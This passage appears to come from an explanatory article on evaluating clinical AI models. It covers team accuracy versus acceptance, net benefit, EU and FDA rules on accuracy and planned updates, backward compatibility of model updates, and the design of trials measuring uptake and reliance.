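The example so far assumes that the doctors accept A's advice as often when it is wrong as when it is right. If they can spot many of its mistakes, 97% of the advice they accept might be right. Team accuracy would then be 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.17 = 0.868, although A's overall accuracy and acceptance rate are unchanged. In 100 cases, the doctors would accept about 39 right recommendations and 1 wrong one, instead of 36 and 4. If they accepted all ten of A's mistakes, only 75% of the accepted advice would be right, and team accuracy would be 0.78, which is worse than the doctors alone.

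The user's own accuracy on the accepted cases matters in the same way. Suppose doctors accept A's advice in the 40% of cases they find hardest, where they would be right only 60% of the time. The gain is 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.12. Adding this to their accuracy across all cases (the first h in the formula, still 0.80) gives a team accuracy of 0.92. A hospital that knows only a model's accuracy and acceptance rate can't tell these situations apart.

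Team accuracy can also hide harm, because a gain reflects only the difference between the mistakes doctors correct and the right diagnoses they abandon. In 1,000 cases, one model might lead doctors to correct 60 mistakes and abandon 20 right diagnoses, while another leads them to correct 45 and abandon 5. Both raise team accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, but the first harms four times as many patients whom doctors would have diagnosed correctly without it.

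### Four ways to choose

The table adds two more models, again on the assumption that users accept right and wrong advice equally often. The last two columns show weighted scores, calculated by multiplying accuracy and acceptance by chosen weights and adding the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Acceptance | Team accuracy | Score with equal weights | Score with 90% of the weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
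| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.840 | 0.650 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.835 | 0.775 | 0.835 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.818 | 0.860 | 0.828 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.824 | 0.720 | 0.816 |

A weighted score gives a point of acceptance the same value for every model. Under the team formula, its value depends on how much more accurate the model is than the user, so 10 more points of acceptance add 1 point to team accuracy for A but only 0.2 for C. With equal weights, C gets the highest score despite having the lowest team accuracy of the four. A weighted score can also rule out a sensible compromise, since no choice of weights gives B the highest score.

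A hospital could instead set a minimum accuracy and pick the most accepted model that meets it. This assumes that accuracy above the minimum has no value. A minimum of 0.80 selects C, 0.85 selects B and 0.88 selects A, so whoever sets the minimum in effect chooses the model. If a model's test score is close to the minimum, chance can also decide whether it qualifies. The minimum should normally be at least as high as the user's own accuracy. Below that level, m − h is negative on average, and the most accepted model may do the most damage.

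A third approach is to remove the models that are clearly inferior and let the people affected choose among the rest. B is better than D on both accuracy and acceptance, so D drops out. A, B and C form the Pareto set, in which any model that is better than another on one measure is worse on the other. This approach avoids fixing the weights in advance, but it assumes that the chart includes every measure that matters. If users accepted D's advice mainly when it was right, so that 97% of the accepted advice was correct, D's team accuracy would be 0.902, higher than any figure in the table. Adding measures reduces this risk, but with many measures hardly any model drops out, and the choice then depends largely on which people take part.

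Users can help decide which measures to use when comparing models. *User-centred design for machine learning in health care* (2022) describes six workshops with care managers at an academic medical centre. The managers' working routines directly influenced what a proposed risk score would predict, how often it would run and how developers would evaluate it.

The fourth approach, clinical net benefit, gives different weights to the two kinds of error. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin popularised it in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis. For a model that raises alarms,

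net benefit = true alarms / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which a doctor would want to act. As in metric elicitation, which can supply t, this threshold sets the relative cost of the two errors. At a t of 10%, each false alarm costs a ninth as much as a true alarm gains.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Model X raises 80 true and 180 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.18 / 9 = 0.060. Model Y raises 65 true and 90 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.055. X is therefore better if staff act on every alarm. If they act on a random half of X's alarms and 80% of Y's, the net benefits fall to 0.030 and 0.044, and Y is better. But if the half of X's alarms they act on includes 60 of the 80 true ones, X's net benefit is 0.052, and X is better.

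Net benefit can also mislead by crediting a model with patients whom staff would have treated anyway. A hospital can largely avoid both problems by calculating net benefit from the staff's final decisions, with and without each model. This is the best of the four approaches for most alarms, because it counts acceptance only where it changes care. However, it requires a study with real users, and t must reflect how patients and clinicians weigh the errors. A hospital with only test data could rule out models below a minimum accuracy, then pilot the rest.

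### Who sets the minimum?

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, including medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found that European standards bodies had not yet adopted a standard to settle this. They expect future standards to describe procedures and leave the hard choices open. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, therefore decides first what level is appropriate, and enforcement agencies may later have to judge whether it chose well.

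How accurate a model needs to be depends on how it will be used. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' example of skin-cancer detection, a system that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should perform better than dermatologists, while one that only supports a family doctor might need less accuracy. The choice of measure matters as much as the level required. One app's makers advertised an accuracy of 99.8%, but if 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a system that never flags anyone is also 99.8% accurate.

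The Act requires providers to document which measures they used, why those measures are suitable, and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a provider's priorities are easier to inspect when it reports precision and recall separately instead of as one combined score. Setting a minimum for each measure still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how high each minimum should be.

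Acceptance could also be part of this assessment. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission has explained that accuracy here means the system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for. If that task is to advise a doctor, evidence about the doctor's final decisions seems relevant. But high acceptance should not compensate for a weak model, because doctors may accept all of its advice on a busy night, and the doctor and model together are then only as accurate as the model alone. A sensible provider would set one minimum accuracy for the model alone and another for the two together.

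### Replacing a model that users know

Users learn where a model is reliable, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a model's predictions about which elderly patients will return to hospital. The developer then replaces this 95% accurate model with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

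Suppose a fifth of the patients are elderly and the old model was always right about them. The doctor accepts all its advice about these patients and decides the other cases alone with 97% accuracy. Team accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.976. If all the new model's mistakes concern elderly patients, it is wrong about 10% of them, and team accuracy falls by 2 points to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.956, even though the new model is 3 points more accurate than the old one.

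Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. To raise the score, they add a penalty to the training loss for errors in cases that the old model got right:

total loss = prediction loss in all cases + λ × prediction loss in cases the old model got right

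With λ at 1, a new error counts twice as much as an error that the old model also made.

An experiment tested the effect of updates using a game where online workers decided whether objects were defective. A simulated assistant called Marvin gave advice that was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also pay for a correct answer, which left them with no gain or loss. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

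When the update introduced no new errors, players' scores improved. When it introduced errors in new places, they scored lower than with the old, less accurate Marvin. A player who accepted everything would have gained an average of 1 cent a round from either update, so the harm came from players' outdated beliefs about where Marvin failed. The game gave players immediate feedback, and their scores settled again as they learned the new pattern. Doctors may take longer to adjust because they often learn late, or never, whether a prediction was right.

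Ordinary retraining can produce incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues used 200 records to train a simple model to predict hospital deaths, then used 5,000 to train its replacement. AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model correctly classified only 40% of the cases that the old one had, a compatibility of 0.40. For a small neural network, compatibility was 0.76. The two simple models' thresholds may explain part of the lower figure. At a compatibility of 0.40, an update can match the old model's accuracy only if the old model was right in 62.5% of cases or fewer, and predicting survival for every patient would usually be more accurate than that.

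Adding the penalty at first increased compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but reaching high compatibility required a larger loss. Penalising only new errors worked better than training the new model to match the old one's probabilities, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence less reliable. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to individual users, who may rely on a model for different kinds of cases.

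### Compatibility for risk scores

The compatibility score depends on where developers set the alarm threshold. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, give an example in which the old and new models both rank patients perfectly, yet the score can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new model's threshold. This is a serious weakness for tools that rank patients, such as a list of which emergency department patients need attention first.

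Their alternative, rank-based compatibility, uses pairs of patients, as AUROC does. A pair is ranked correctly when the patient who had the event gets a higher risk than the one who didn't. Compatibility is the share of the old model's correct pairs that the new model also ranks correctly. In one illustration, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new one ranks 28 correctly, including 25 of the original 26, so compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96.

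High compatibility scores are less impressive than they look, because two good models must rank many of the same pairs correctly. If the old model's AUROC is 0.80 and the new one's is 0.85, compatibility can't be lower than (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.81. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good score.

Training can also account for compatibility by adding a smooth measure of incompatibility to the usual prediction loss. Researchers tested this on 8,577 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, using 1,000 to build the original model, 5,000 to build the updates and the rest to compare them. In each of 40 repetitions, they gave ordinary training a fair chance by making 150 ordinary updates and picking the one with the best balance of AUROC and compatibility.

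With equal weights on the two parts of the loss function and on the two selection measures, compatibility was 0.966, compared with 0.947 for the best ordinary updates. The share of correct pairs that an update reversed fell by about a third, from 5.3% to 3.4%. AUROC was 0.009 lower, with a confidence interval from a drop of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011. That interval doesn't rule out a drop large enough to matter, although Ötles and colleagues describe the result as better compatibility without a significant loss of AUROC. Of 121 combinations of weights, 57 significantly improved compatibility without a statistically significant drop in AUROC.

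The study didn't test the models with users, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would notice the difference. Both compatibility scores also don't account for what users have learned about the old model's mistakes. If nurses have learned to dismiss its alarms about patients recovering from surgery, they may keep dismissing them after an update makes those alarms reliable. An update with perfect compatibility could therefore do little good until someone tells the nurses what has changed.

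Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Deploying clinical machine learning?*, interviewed practitioners at two Boston hospitals and suggest that hospitals run both the old and new versions of a model for a while after an update, alerting users when the two versions' predictions differ substantially. This could draw attention to cases where old habits are most likely to mislead, though too many alerts would add to the burden on staff.

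### American rules on planned changes

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This would make frequent retraining slow. A law passed in 2022 allows manufacturers to get approval for planned changes in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in final form in August 2025. It recommends a plan with three parts:

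1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under the 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, a significant change outside the plan, or one that fails the agreed tests, will probably need a new application. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow an authorised plan.

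One of the agency's examples is close to the choice between accuracy and acceptance. A manufacturer wants to retrain an intensive-care monitor to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows the update if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity (recall) stays within an agreed margin of the original. This rule sets a minimum on one measure and then requires an improvement on another, so the manufacturer can't make the alarm more tolerable by missing many more emergencies. If every update is compared with the original device, as in this example, small losses in sensitivity can't build up over successive updates.

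Meeting these limits would not guarantee compatibility, because an update can have the same sensitivity as the old model but miss different patients. A manufacturer could add a minimum compatibility score to its tests. The FDA also suggests that a plan might cover, for example, how the company will tell users about changes in performance, whether they can decline an update and whether the company can restore the previous version. For a device with an authorised plan, the agency recommends warning users in the labelling that updates may change how it performs.

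Weighing accuracy against acceptance is harder when a model learns continuously from overrides or ratings. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and for versions that adapt to a particular hospital, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what can change. For a model that learns from acceptance, one sensible limit would be to require each update to pass a test on a fixed set of cases with known outcomes before it takes effect.

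The rules are still developing. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the coming year include finishing its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, which has been a draft since January 2025. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which writes text or creates images, after asking for public comments in an August discussion paper (FDA, 2026). Other countries may adopt similar plans for updates. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt them.

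### A trial of acceptance and outcomes

Tests on stored data can't show how users will respond to a model. The FDA suggests that manufacturers changing a device ask whether such tests are enough or whether users need to interact with the changed version. A hospital choosing between two models could run a trial that measures uptake, appropriate reliance and patient outcomes separately.

The trial would randomly assign wards to model A, model B or usual care. Doctors might apply what they learned from a model's advice about one patient to another in the usual-care group if patients were assigned individually, although that would be simpler. Both models would run silently on every ward, so researchers could identify the patients each would have flagged under usual care.

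Uptake is the share of recommendations that staff follow, minus the share of comparable patients who receive the same treatment under usual care. The subtraction matters because, in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study, clinicians who never saw the AI's advice still matched it a third of the time.

Researchers could measure appropriate reliance by asking clinicians to record a plan for a random sample of patients before seeing the model's advice. Experts would later judge the initial plan, the advice and the final decision without knowing which came from the model. Researchers could then count how often clinicians replaced a poor plan with good advice, and how often they gave up a good plan for bad advice. Giving deliberately wrong advice about real patients would be unethical, but researchers could test the same clinicians with it in simulated cases.

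For outcomes, researchers would compare all flagged patients by assigned group, including those whose doctors rejected the advice, because doctors choose whom to treat. Together, the three measures would help explain a disappointing result:

| Uptake | Reliance | Outcomes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Staff reject much good advice | No better | The trial hardly tested the treatment |
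| High | Staff accept much bad advice | No better or worse | Over-reliance cancels the benefit of good advice |
| High | Staff mostly accept good advice and reject bad | No better | The treatment doesn't work, or comes too late |

The Vanderbilt trial comes close to this design, since it randomised patients and measured both uptake and blood clots. But it could not show which refusals were right, and low uptake left it little chance of detecting a benefit. The teams followed the advice for only 74 of the flagged stays. About 5.4% of flagged stays in the control group involved a clot. Even if the treatment had halved that risk, it would have prevented only about two clots in a group that had 77 clots.

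An outcome trial needs many more patients when uptake is low. If staff follow 26% of the advice and every patient treated according to it benefits equally, the average effect is about a quarter of what full uptake would produce. Detecting that smaller effect takes roughly 15 times as many patients, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A short pilot that measures uptake and reliance could therefore spare a hospital a large outcome trial of advice that staff rarely follow.
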